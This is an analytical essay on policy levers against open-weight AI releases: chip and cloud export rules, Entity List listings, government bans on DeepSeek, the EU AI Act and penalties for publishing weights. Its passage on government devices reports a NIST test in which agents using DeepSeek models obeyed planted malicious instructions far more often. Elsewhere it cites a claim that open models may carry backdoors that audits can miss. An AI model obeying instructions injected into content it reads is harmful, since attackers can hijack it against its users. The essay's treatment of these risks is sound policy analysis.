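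American law covers most of this chain through the foreign direct product rule. A product made abroad falls under US export controls if its maker used certain American technology or software, or a factory whose essential equipment was made with it. Suppose a Thai company orders servers that a Taiwanese firm has built around Taiwanese-made chips. The servers and their parts have never passed through the United States, but the seller may still need an American licence because the chip factory uses American tools. The version of the rule for AI chips applies worldwide (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). American officials can't inspect every warehouse in Asia, so the rule depends largely on companies' fear of losing future shipments.

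The Entity List applies these controls to particular firms. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides whom to list. To send a listed firm controlled goods, suppliers need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the list. BIS generally applies a presumption of denial, which means it refuses unless the supplier gives a strong reason for approval. A listing doesn't freeze the firm's money or stop Americans from buying its products.

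### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies that couldn't lawfully buy the best chips could still rent time on them in a third country and use them over the internet. The speech-recognition company iFlyTek used Nvidia's A100 chips this way, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. Such deals became very common across Asia after 2022.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November, restricts cloud rentals of advanced chips. It covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows, or is aware of a high probability, that the centre gives such companies access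 to more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP).

TPP measures a chip's speed as the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit values, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so the 758th H100 crosses it. The table uses the chip ratings in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

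| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

With 757 H100s, a firm could repeat the training of DeepSeek V3 in about five months. The threshold therefore allows a firm to train a model that was among the best open ones two years ago, but probably not a frontier model of 2026. The threshold is less than half the 26,900,000 TPP that an earlier American regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have let each customer buy per year without a licence.

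BIS adds together all the covered customers of a data centre and of any centres linked to it. A Chinese firm could perhaps rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected centres. That would help it serve more users but not train one large model. The chips in a training run must constantly exchange results, so the centres would have to be connected, and BIS would then probably count them as one.

Data centres abroad must now also find out whether Chinese companies own or control their customers, directly or indirectly, and pass enough of this information to their chip suppliers. If a data centre refuses, the supplier must presume that it needs a licence. A centre that obtained its chips lawfully needs its own licence if it later starts renting more than the threshold to covered firms. One already doing so has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or it may "face future export restrictions".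 BIS exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, if the supplier reports the arrangement.

The rule also requires a licence for any advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status under American export controls.

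The export rule as written doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips located in the United States, because those chips have not been exported.

### The dispute over legal authority

BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that the export regulations did not cover providing cloud computing, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The provider ships nothing to its customer, after all. BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over such services. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but it has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore finds it unclear whether BIS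 has authority for every part of the November rule. BIS's support for the bill will make it hard for the agency to argue that it already had this power.

BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". Its regulations already forbade exporting chips without a licence "for an entity" headquartered in China, and it now reads those words as covering chips used mainly by a Chinese company but owned by someone else. It also treats a change to a forbidden use as a transfer of the chips, even if they stay in the same rack. On this reading, a company that devoted more than half of a data centre's computing power to one Chinese customer may have been breaking the law since 2023, and BIS has invited such companies to report themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls these claims about past deals contestable.

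BIS has its strongest legal case when a supplier ships new chips to a data centre knowing that it will serve Chinese firms, because goods cross a border and Congress clearly allowed controls on how foreign buyers use American goods. The case is weaker when a foreign operator already owns the chips and takes on a new customer, and weaker still for rentals that BIS's guidance seemed to permit. Even so, few operators will want to challenge BIS in court, because an operator that wins can still find it hard to buy more chips.

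The dispute matters for deterrence as well as for the data centres, because companies may wait to comply until a court rules, as the Tornado Cash case showed. BIS also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. Licensing officials who opposed a rule might not enforce it energetically.

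### Megaspeed and Apex

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, was a major Nvidia customer. American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it diverted AI chips to China, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, along with five related companies and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba.

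A person familiar with the deals told Reuters that Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in South-East Asia, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. At an assumed price of $3 an hour for each H100, that sum would rent about 53,000 H100s for three years, or 70 times the threshold in the new rule.

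The department cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies were diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users or might start to. Alibaba called the listing erroneous, said that Apex "has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions", and promised to use every legal avenue. Megaspeed also denies wrongdoing. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, pointed out that the department did not describe any specific violation by Apex. Bloomberg also found it unclear what evidence had led to the listing, in a report that Hindustan Times published as *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*.

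Alibaba can ask the committee to remove Apex from the list. It could also sue, but the 2018 export control law exempts most such decisions from the usual grounds for challenging an agency. Alibaba would probably have to make a constitutional argument or prove that the department had exceeded its powers.

Nothing suggests that the openness of Alibaba's Qwen models influenced the listing. A listing based on what a firm might do in future also gives other firms little idea of how to avoid one. DeepSeek also publishes its weights, yet CNA reported that the United States had held off listing it and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, because the administration didn't want to escalate tensions with Beijing.

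### What an embargo leaves to threaten

An embargo denies chips to every company in a country, whatever the company does, while a conditional penalty denies them only to a firm that breaks a stated rule. American policy towards China has mostly been an embargo, with exceptions. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes the policy's first aim as choking off China's access to the future of AI. A Chinese firm can't escape such a policy by keeping its weights private.

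The two policies rely on the same leverage, because the enforcer cannot threaten a releaser with the loss of chips that it already withholds from everyone. In the earlier example, a firm stood to lose 40 if punished and to gain 10 by publishing. If an embargo has already imposed 30 of that loss, the enforcer can threaten only the remaining 10, and even a certain penalty would just cancel the gain.

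The main Chinese releasers are at different points along this scale.

| Developer | Position in early December 2026 | What a conditional threat could still take |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | On the Entity List since January 2025; works with Huawei | Little in the way of chips; access to dollars through an SDN listing |
| DeepSeek | Not listed; also works with Huawei | Chips and other American technology it still uses |
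| Moonshot | Not listed; relies on Nvidia chips abroad and has reportedly given up one large rental | Its remaining rentals, and any that BIS might license |
| Alibaba | One subsidiary listed; rents chips and designs its own | American technology for its cloud business |

A firm with nothing more to lose from sanctions may still change its behaviour to have them lifted. The United States could offer to remove Zhipu from the Entity List if it submitted its next model for testing and agreed to delay publication. Such an exchange is possible, since ZTE regained access to its American suppliers in 2018 after meeting the government's terms. But Zhipu was listed for helping to modernise China's military, and a promise about model weights would not address that concern. Members of Congress would probably ask why a company that helped the Chinese military should get American chips.

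### Denial without deterrence

Supporters of the embargo can reply that a developer without enough chips trains a weaker model or finishes it later, so there is less to release. This doesn't depend on changing anyone's decision to publish, so it works even against a developer that would publish out of conviction or under orders from its government. The enforcer doesn't have to prove intent.

I find no flaw in the logic, but the effect is slow and indiscriminate.

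An embargo on chips and cloud computing does nothing about models that already exist, and it restricts harmless users, such as a hospital's software supplier, as well as developers about to release a dangerous model. Its value therefore depends on how much it slows the development of the next model.

Smuggling weakens efforts to deny chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling* (2025), estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. More recently, investigators found Nvidia's B300 chips in a data centre used by China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. The Commerce Department took about two years to list Megaspeed after the investigation began, long enough to train several generations of models.

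New rules also won't remove the chips already in China, which will keep working for years. The United States has also agreed to license some sales of the H200 to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that these sales will help China to develop better frontier models. An H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as an H100, so the United States now allows some sales to China of a chip whose rental in Malaysia it restricts.

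China's own chips are the main long-term threat to the embargo. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC made the processor in Huawei's 2023 phone at 7 nanometres, well beyond the level the controls were meant to allow. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* says American officials underestimated how far developers could get by combining many weaker chips, which works but wastes electricity. Huawei's shipments of AI processors are growing quickly, and Alibaba hopes its own designs will make up for the loss of rented chips. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the controls of October 2023 as a bet that time was on America's side even as China hurried to replace American technology. The November rule is meant to improve those odds by making it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign chip factories.

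The effect on releases is hard to measure. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025 and K3 in July 2026, so even a K4 delayed to mid-2027 would roughly fit the same yearly pace. Open models have stayed about half a year behind the closed frontier despite four years of controls. Without the controls, that gap might have closed or stayed the same.

On the present evidence, the embargo probably gives defenders some extra time, but it has not stopped Chinese firms from publishing models close to the frontier.

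### Why scarce chips can favour release

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, thinks a chip shortage makes open release more attractive. A company with a closed model must serve every customer from its own or rented machines. If it publishes the weights, other companies can serve customers too. Chan told Scientific American, in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, that release unlocks "all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". Moonshot had stopped taking new subscriptions at the time, so it was turning away customers whom an outside host could have served.

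The November rule may strengthen this incentive. If Moonshot rents a large data centre in Malaysia to sell access to a closed model, the centre needs a licence. If Moonshot publishes the weights and an American company serves the same model from the same building to customers in Europe, the computing power no longer goes to a Chinese firm, so the rule seems not to apply. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the centre still needs a licence if it supplies models to Chinese companies. Moonshot could also earn some money from the American host through its licence on the weights.

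Chan doesn't claim that the controls fully explain why Chinese firms release weights, and other evidence supports his caution. Meta began publishing its Llama models in 2023 although it had plenty of chips. Chinese firms also release weights to win users abroad and because their government encourages it. Still, an enforcer that wants fewer open releases should worry that the embargo makes closed models harder to sell. It may give Chinese firms more reason to publish their models while making those models weaker.

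### Making access depend on conduct

The United States has attached conditions to chips before, but none about publishing weights. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, officials would have considered the security requirements that a buyer accepted, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). BIS never enforced that rule, and the November rule formally repealed it. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) went further, proposing that countries with advanced chips regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with others, and use export controls to keep outsiders from undercutting them. Another country could gain access to chips by adopting similar safety rules, which might include limits on releasing the most dangerous models.

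BIS could try something narrower under its existing rule, which provides for case-by-case review of data-centre licences with no presumption of denial. It could license a centre to serve Moonshot on condition that Moonshot lets outside testers examine each frontier model before publication and withholds any that fails an agreed test. A breach would end the licence. This would give Moonshot a reason to comply that it lacked in July, when nobody offered to spare it if it kept K3 private.

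Rented chips are better suited to enforcement than sold ones because a data centre operator can cut off a customer within hours, whereas a buyer keeps its chips even if it later releases model weights. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers suggested that manufacturers could narrow this difference by building in a mechanism that stops a chip from working unless its owner regularly renews a licence. Buyers would have to trust the US government not to switch off their chips over an unrelated dispute, and many would prefer a slower Chinese chip without the mechanism.

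A developer needs the most chips during training and far fewer once it has decided to publish, especially if others will host the model. Any threat to withdraw computing power is therefore weakest when the firm is choosing whether to release, because by then it mainly affects the firm's next model. An enforcer could ask for commitments before training begins and license the chips for a few months at a time.

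Conditional access also lets Chinese developers use more American chips than a strict embargo would. People who mainly fear China's military will see that as too large a concession, but those more worried about the irreversible release of a dangerous model have more reason to accept it, provided that testers can recognise such a model and Beijing allows its companies to agree to the conditions.

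## Government bans on DeepSeek and other foreign open models

A government with little control over a foreign developer's chips may still have some control over the developer's customers. Governments in Europe, Asia, Australia and the United States have acted against DeepSeek since January 2025, and news reports call most of their measures bans. Few of these measures affect the weights, and none punishes the company for publishing them.

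### Four measures called bans

A regulator can try to get an app removed from app stores. New users then can't install it, but the website and existing copies may keep working. A government can also block a service on its own employees' devices, which leaves everyone else free to use it. A procurement ban bars agencies from buying products that contain the model, even from an American company that runs it on American servers. The broadest ban would forbid private companies from hosting or using the weights.

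People can use an open model without going through its developer. An office worker who types a question into DeepSeek's app sends it to servers in China. If she uses DeepSeek's R1 through an American host, only the host receives the question. If her employer runs R1 on its own machines, nobody outside the organization receives it. Removing the app would affect only the use that sends data to China.

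| Government | Date | Main ground | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | Data protection | DeepSeek's handling of personal data from people in Italy |
| Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | Information security | Use by public bodies |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | Protective security | DeepSeek's products and web services on government devices |
| South Korea | February 2025 | Data protection | Access from three ministries' computers |
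| Germany (Berlin) | 27 June 2025 | Data protection | Nothing directly; the regulator asked app stores to consider removal |
| US agencies and states | From January 2025 | Security | Use on government devices |
| US Department of Defense | December 2025 | National security | AI from DeepSeek or its parent, including contractors' use in defence work |
| US civilian agencies | 24 July 2026 | Supply-chain security | Buying or using DeepSeek products, and using products built with them |

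### Data protection and the app stores

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, asked DeepSeek for information on 28 January 2025. The company replied the next day that it had never entered the Italian market, had removed its app from the Italian stores and was not subject to EU data protection law. The authority then found that the website still worked in Italy. Its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy immediately. Among other failings, DeepSeek had published its privacy policy only in English, had no representative in the EU and stored users' data in China without the required safeguards. The decision covers the service DeepSeek runs and does not mention the weights.

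South Korea got more cooperation from DeepSeek. The company suspended new downloads of its app in February 2025, after the country's privacy commission began an investigation. In April the commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the user prompts it had transferred to Volcano, a Chinese cloud service, and appoint a representative in South Korea. If DeepSeek accepted within ten days, the recommendations would have the force of an official order, and the company would have to report back within 60 days, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). DeepSeek published a privacy policy in Korean and reopened downloads on 28 April. Lee's *DeepSeek resumes services in South Korea after privacy compliance* (2025) reported that the company had accepted the recommendations, but The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea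 After Two Months* described the acceptance as partial.

The Korean commission succeeded for much the same reasons as the US government did with ZTE. It made demands the company could meet, and the company could expect to resume business after meeting them. A regulator could make similar demands about testing a model before release, but the commission was concerned only with personal data.

On 6 May 2025, the Berlin data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German stores or bring its data transfers within the law, but DeepSeek did not comply, according to Information Security Buzz. The commissioner then notified Apple and Google of the app as illegal content, according to a press release from the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025). The Decoder's *Deepseek faces possible removal from German app stores* explains that the notice relied on Article 16 of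 the EU's Digital Services Act. Such a notice obliges a platform to review the content but does not order its removal. A platform that leaves plainly illegal content online after a notice may become liable for it. This allowed the commissioner to put pressure on two companies with offices in the EU, although DeepSeek had none there.

### Government devices and purchases

The Pentagon's network agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, and NASA, the Navy and the Commerce Department also barred it from government devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. Texas, Virginia, New York and Tennessee imposed similar limits on state employees. These early blocks were mostly precautions. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened* reported that the Department of Agriculture had recorded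 only one attempt to reach DeepSeek by late June 2025, five months after blocking it.

Congress went beyond devices in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* (text in AGORA, a database of AI laws). The section requires the Department of Defense to remove any AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the investment firm behind it, and forbids contractors to use such AI in their work for the department. This covers the weights as well as the app, because an R1 model on an American server is still AI that DeepSeek developed. The department can grant waivers for purposes such as research or security testing. For other Chinese developers, the law requires the secretary only to "consider" guidance.

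The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) extended the policy to civilian agencies in Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01. The order rests on a 2018 supply-chain security law, under which a council of federal agencies recommends products to exclude. It requires agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and to remove its products, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Contractors must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors have supplied such products or used them in federal work, and must report any they find within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

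The phrase about third-party products is broad and not very clear. It plainly covers a search tool that runs on R1. It may also cover a model that an American company fine-tuned from R1, and perhaps software that a programmer wrote with DeepSeek's help. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that parallel orders for the military and the intelligence agencies are narrower.

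DHS justified the order mainly by citing the risk that data would reach the Chinese government. DeepSeek's servers are in China, the company collects personal details from account holders, and employees might type sensitive material into prompts. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* noted that some of these concerns could apply to American models too. These data concerns don't apply when an agency runs the weights on its own secure machines. DHS also cited flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app and warned that the models themselves might contain malware or other vulnerabilities.

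The US standards agency NIST found better evidence of a weakness in the models than DHS gave. It tested how easily an attacker could hijack AI agents by planting malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents using the most secure DeepSeek model in the test were 12 times more likely to obey those instructions than agents using American models, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). An agency would have this problem wherever it ran the weights. The result applies only to the versions NIST tested, so it justifies testing each model before use more than it justifies a permanent ban on one company.

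None of these reasons would disappear if DeepSeek stopped publishing weights. DHS's main worry would get worse, because agencies could then use a new DeepSeek model only by sending data to the company. The order therefore gives DeepSeek no reason to keep a model closed. It could not have deterred a release that summer anyway, since the secretary signed it on 24 July and the department made it public only in October. (CyberScoop dates his letter to 26 June.)

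### American plans to restrict private use

The DHS order leaves private companies free to run DeepSeek's models outside federal work, but US officials have considered going further at least twice. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List and drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers over technology supply chains. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Security officials also discussed an advisory to discourage the models' use. Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all these plans.

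The Entity List doesn't cover model downloads, although Axios described it as a way to cut off American access to the models. Many companies might still drop a listed firm's model out of caution.

The supply-chain rules could have come closer to a real ban. In 2024 the Commerce Department used the same powers against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. It stopped new sales in July and updates at the end of September, but did not penalise people who kept using the software. Antivirus software soon becomes nearly useless without updates, so most users had good reason to replace it. A similar rule against DeepSeek would stop some commercial hosting but leave private copies about as useful as before, because model weights keep working without updates. These powers also rest partly on IEEPA, so users could invoke its exemption for informational materials.

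Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived White House plans to restrict Chinese open models in July 2026. The president's chief of staff and the Treasury and commerce secretaries debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. After an outcry from technology companies, they turned to making American models more competitive, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The effect of a cloud ban would have depended largely on what counted as doing business with a developer. A cloud company can host DeepSeek's R1 under its permissive licence without dealing with DeepSeek, but a large host of K3 needs an agreement with Moonshot, so a ban on such dealings would have affected K3 more than R1.

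In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported that the White House did not plan to publish the text, which states that it does not restrict open models after their release. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. But the framework did not rule out procurement bans or sanctions under other laws.

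The November 2026 proposal would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models but would not ban it. Officials hoped disclosure would discourage such use without angering industry or Beijing, according to the Reuters report in Hindustan Times. It was unclear whether the idea had much support inside the administration. Two House committee chairmen were already investigating Airbnb and two other American companies over their use of Chinese models. Airbnb said it used only a few such models, all through approved American providers that kept its data separate.

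If Airbnb gave up Qwen under this pressure, Airbnb and its American provider would bear the immediate loss. Alibaba would lose some influence and perhaps a future customer, but no subscription revenue. The rule would also be hard to apply to models inside other products. The coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, so thousands of companies may use a Chinese model without knowing it. Representative John Moolenaar, one of the two chairmen, welcomed the proposal and argued that Chinese models pose risks even when they run on American infrastructure.

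### The European Union's powers over dangerous models

The EU's AI Act comes closer than any of these bans to penalising a dangerous release. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The act exempts most open models from some of the paperwork, but not models with "systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced ones. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

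A common estimate of training computation multiplies six by the number of parameters active for each token and by the number of training tokens. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations.

That is a third of the threshold, although V3 was one of the best open models of its time. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities justify it.

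The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and access to the model for its own tests. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that does not comply up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

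The rules also apply to foreign developers and to models that a company gives away. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat an upload to a public repository as one way to place a model on the EU market. A developer can try to avoid this by excluding the EU in its licence, as Meta did with the multimodal Llama 4 models. A European business that builds such a model into a product may take on the developer's duties. Anyone in Europe can still get the files from someone who ignores the licence.

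A recall can't retrieve a file that people have already downloaded. The Commission could make a developer remove its official page and stop serving European customers. European regulators could also act against businesses that sell products based on the model. But they would rarely know about a copy on a private computer, and the act places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Someone who used the model to commit a crime would already be breaking other laws.

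The act can deter releases because some of its duties apply beforehand. A company that publishes its weights can no longer monitor or ban users, so it may be unable to show that it has reduced a serious risk enough. The developer of a sufficiently dangerous model therefore faces a higher expected penalty if it publishes the weights than if it does not. The American threats against Moonshot did not create this difference. The act is a weaker deterrent for firms outside Europe, because a Chinese developer with no European assets could refuse to pay a penalty and would then mainly risk losing European customers.

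### What exclusion does to the releaser

DeepSeek earns nothing when someone downloads R1, so a government ban can reduce its income mainly by cutting sales of hosted access and hurting its chances of winning large customers. Losing federal employees as users probably had little effect, since few of them seem to have tried to use DeepSeek. The requirements for contractors may matter more, because a software company with both federal and private customers might drop DeepSeek from all its products to avoid checking each one separately.

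An app ban can make open release more attractive to developers that expect foreign regulators to exclude their services. If DeepSeek's models were closed, it would lose nearly all its Italian users if it lost its app and website in Italy. Because the weights are open, those users can switch to another host, and DeepSeek keeps some of its influence.

The Entity List has not deterred Zhipu's investors either. The company had been on the list for a year when its shares began trading in Hong Kong in January 2026. By mid-June they had risen more than 800%, including a jump of over 30% on the Monday after the company released GLM-5.2, according to Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*. The US government had just cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, and Zhipu promoted its own as something no government could withdraw. An SDN listing would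 test investors' confidence more severely than the Entity List has.

The usage figures show no sign of a wider move away from Chinese models after the DHS order. In early June 2026 the four most used models on OpenRouter came from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi. Global Times reported that Chinese models again took the top four places, with DeepSeek first, in the 30 days to 18 November, almost exactly the month after DHS published its order.

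These figures can't show that bans are ineffective. The order never applied to most of OpenRouter's customers, so the comparison can at most show whether it deterred anyone else. OpenRouter counts tokens, not users, so a few developers running long automated tasks weigh heavily in the totals. It doesn't count use by companies that run the weights on their own machines. A ranking can also stay the same while the leaders lose share, and the June figure covers only one week. Comparing private use before and after a country banned hosting would be far more informative.

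### What it costs the country that excludes

The most visible effect of excluding Chinese models is higher prices. In June 2026, DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, while Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $50. This comparison overstates the saving for many tasks, because Fable 5 is much more capable and a business that lost DeepSeek could often switch to a cheaper American model. But Axios reported in July that powerful American alternatives were still limited, and the price difference would hurt start-ups with little money most.

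Excluding these models would also reduce competition for OpenAI and Anthropic. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 27 July that his company opposed a blanket ban and preferred controls based on what a model can do and how people might misuse it, according to TechRepublic.

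Supporters of exclusion see the shift in demand as a benefit. In his July letter to the commerce secretary, Senator Cotton proposed extending the DeepSeek prohibitions to more Chinese models and barring all federal contractors from using them. He argued that open models may contain backdoors that audits can miss, and that a ban would encourage American companies to build alternatives. Both arguments have some force for government systems, where a single compromised model could expose secrets and the state is deciding only what it will use itself. They are weaker for a shop that uses Qwen to sort customer complaints. Neither argument addresses the danger of publishing weights, since an American alternative would presumably be open too.

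An enforcer concerned with that danger could follow Amodei's approach and bar hosts from serving any model, American or Chinese, that was released without passing an agreed safety test. Developers could avoid the ban by testing models before release and withholding any that failed. A ban would hurt a company like Moonshot most, because it earns licence fees from large hosts. DeepSeek charges hosts no such fees, so it would lose mainly users and reputation. Hosts in other countries could still serve both companies' models.

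## Criminal and civil penalties for publishing weights

Bans on foreign models put pressure on a developer only through its customers. A government has far more power over developers on its own territory, where it can search offices, seize bank accounts and arrest people without another country's help. But American law gives officials few clear grounds to punish someone for publishing a model's weights. China has drafted clearer rules, though they would allow most releases.

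### What a government can threaten at home

Executives probably fear prison most, because their company can't serve the sentence for them. But serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind. Under US federal law, people who distribute instructions for making explosives or weapons of mass destruction risk up to 20 years in prison, but only if they intend the instructions to be used for a violent crime or know that a recipient plans to use them for one. A developer that releases weights publicly normally has neither that intention nor that knowledge.

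Regulators can often impose civil fines without proving intent, but many fines are too small to change a firm's decision. If the firm's gain of 10 from publishing in the earlier example represents $10 million, a guaranteed fine of $1 million would reduce it to $9 million, and the firm would still publish.

Victims can also sue. A hospital that lost money in a cyberattack would have to show that the developer released the model carelessly and that this caused the damage, while the developer would blame the attackers. The US Supreme Court has been reluctant to treat a company as an accomplice merely because criminals used something it supplied to everyone. It ruled for Twitter in a 2023 case about the Islamic State, and for the gunmaker Smith & Wesson in a 2025 case brought by Mexico. Neither ruling prevents an ordinary negligence claim. A disclaimer in the model's licence would not bind a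 hospital that never agreed to it.

Lawsuits also deter too little when a developer can't pay for all the damage it might cause, a problem the economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1986. If a release has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, the expected harm is $100 million. But a developer worth $200 million can't lose more than it has, so it expects to pay at most $2 million. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would want to test the model before covering the release.

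Finally, a court or agency can order a developer not to publish. Because such an order takes effect before any copies exist, it is the most useful of these measures to an enforcer and the hardest to defend in US courts.

### Export law and the exclusion for published information

American export law covers software and technical information as well as goods, but excludes anything "published". Under BIS's regulations, information counts as published when its owner makes it available to the public without restricting further distribution, for instance by posting it on an open website. An American developer might therefore need a licence to send a model's weights to a customer in Shanghai, but not to post them online for anyone to download. The least restrictive releases again have the most protection, because a developer that forbade users to pass the weights on might lose the exclusion.

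The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 kept this distinction. It required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including some trained abroad on controlled chips. It exempted published weights, and closed models weaker than the best open one. BIS reasoned that open models had large benefits and that none had yet reached the threshold. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and has since repealed it. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares American policy to guarding a factory while its blueprints are online. If anything, the comparison is too mild, because weights are closer to the finished machine than to its blueprints.

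BIS wrote the exclusion for published material and can narrow it. It kept strong encryption software under control even after publication, though it later let programmers post source code if they notified the government. In 2020 it also kept control of files that let a machine make a gun, so posting them requires a licence even if they are free. BIS could do the same for weights above a tested level of danger.

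A person who deliberately broke the export rules would then risk 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The maximum civil penalty is about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A free release has no transaction value to double, but BIS might count each foreign download as a separate violation, in which case the maximum for 1,000 downloads would be about $375 million.

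### What the June letters mean for an open release

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used a faster method against Anthropic: an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for something the general rules may allow. According to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted those employees and a list of trusted partners for Mythos 5. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), the department granted the exemption because the commerce secretary had found the safeguards appropriate. The department never published either letter in the Federal Register, the official journal of new rules.

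According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on a 2018 law that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation against supplying military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreign person in the world, or for treating access to a hosted model as an export. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

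The department would have a better argument against an open release, because the file itself crosses the border. The developer would answer that its weights are no longer subject to export controls once it posts them. The department could reply that the weights were still unpublished when it sent the letter, so uploading them was an unlicensed export. BIS doesn't normally require permission to publish, which favours the developer, but few executives would want to risk a criminal trial to settle the question.

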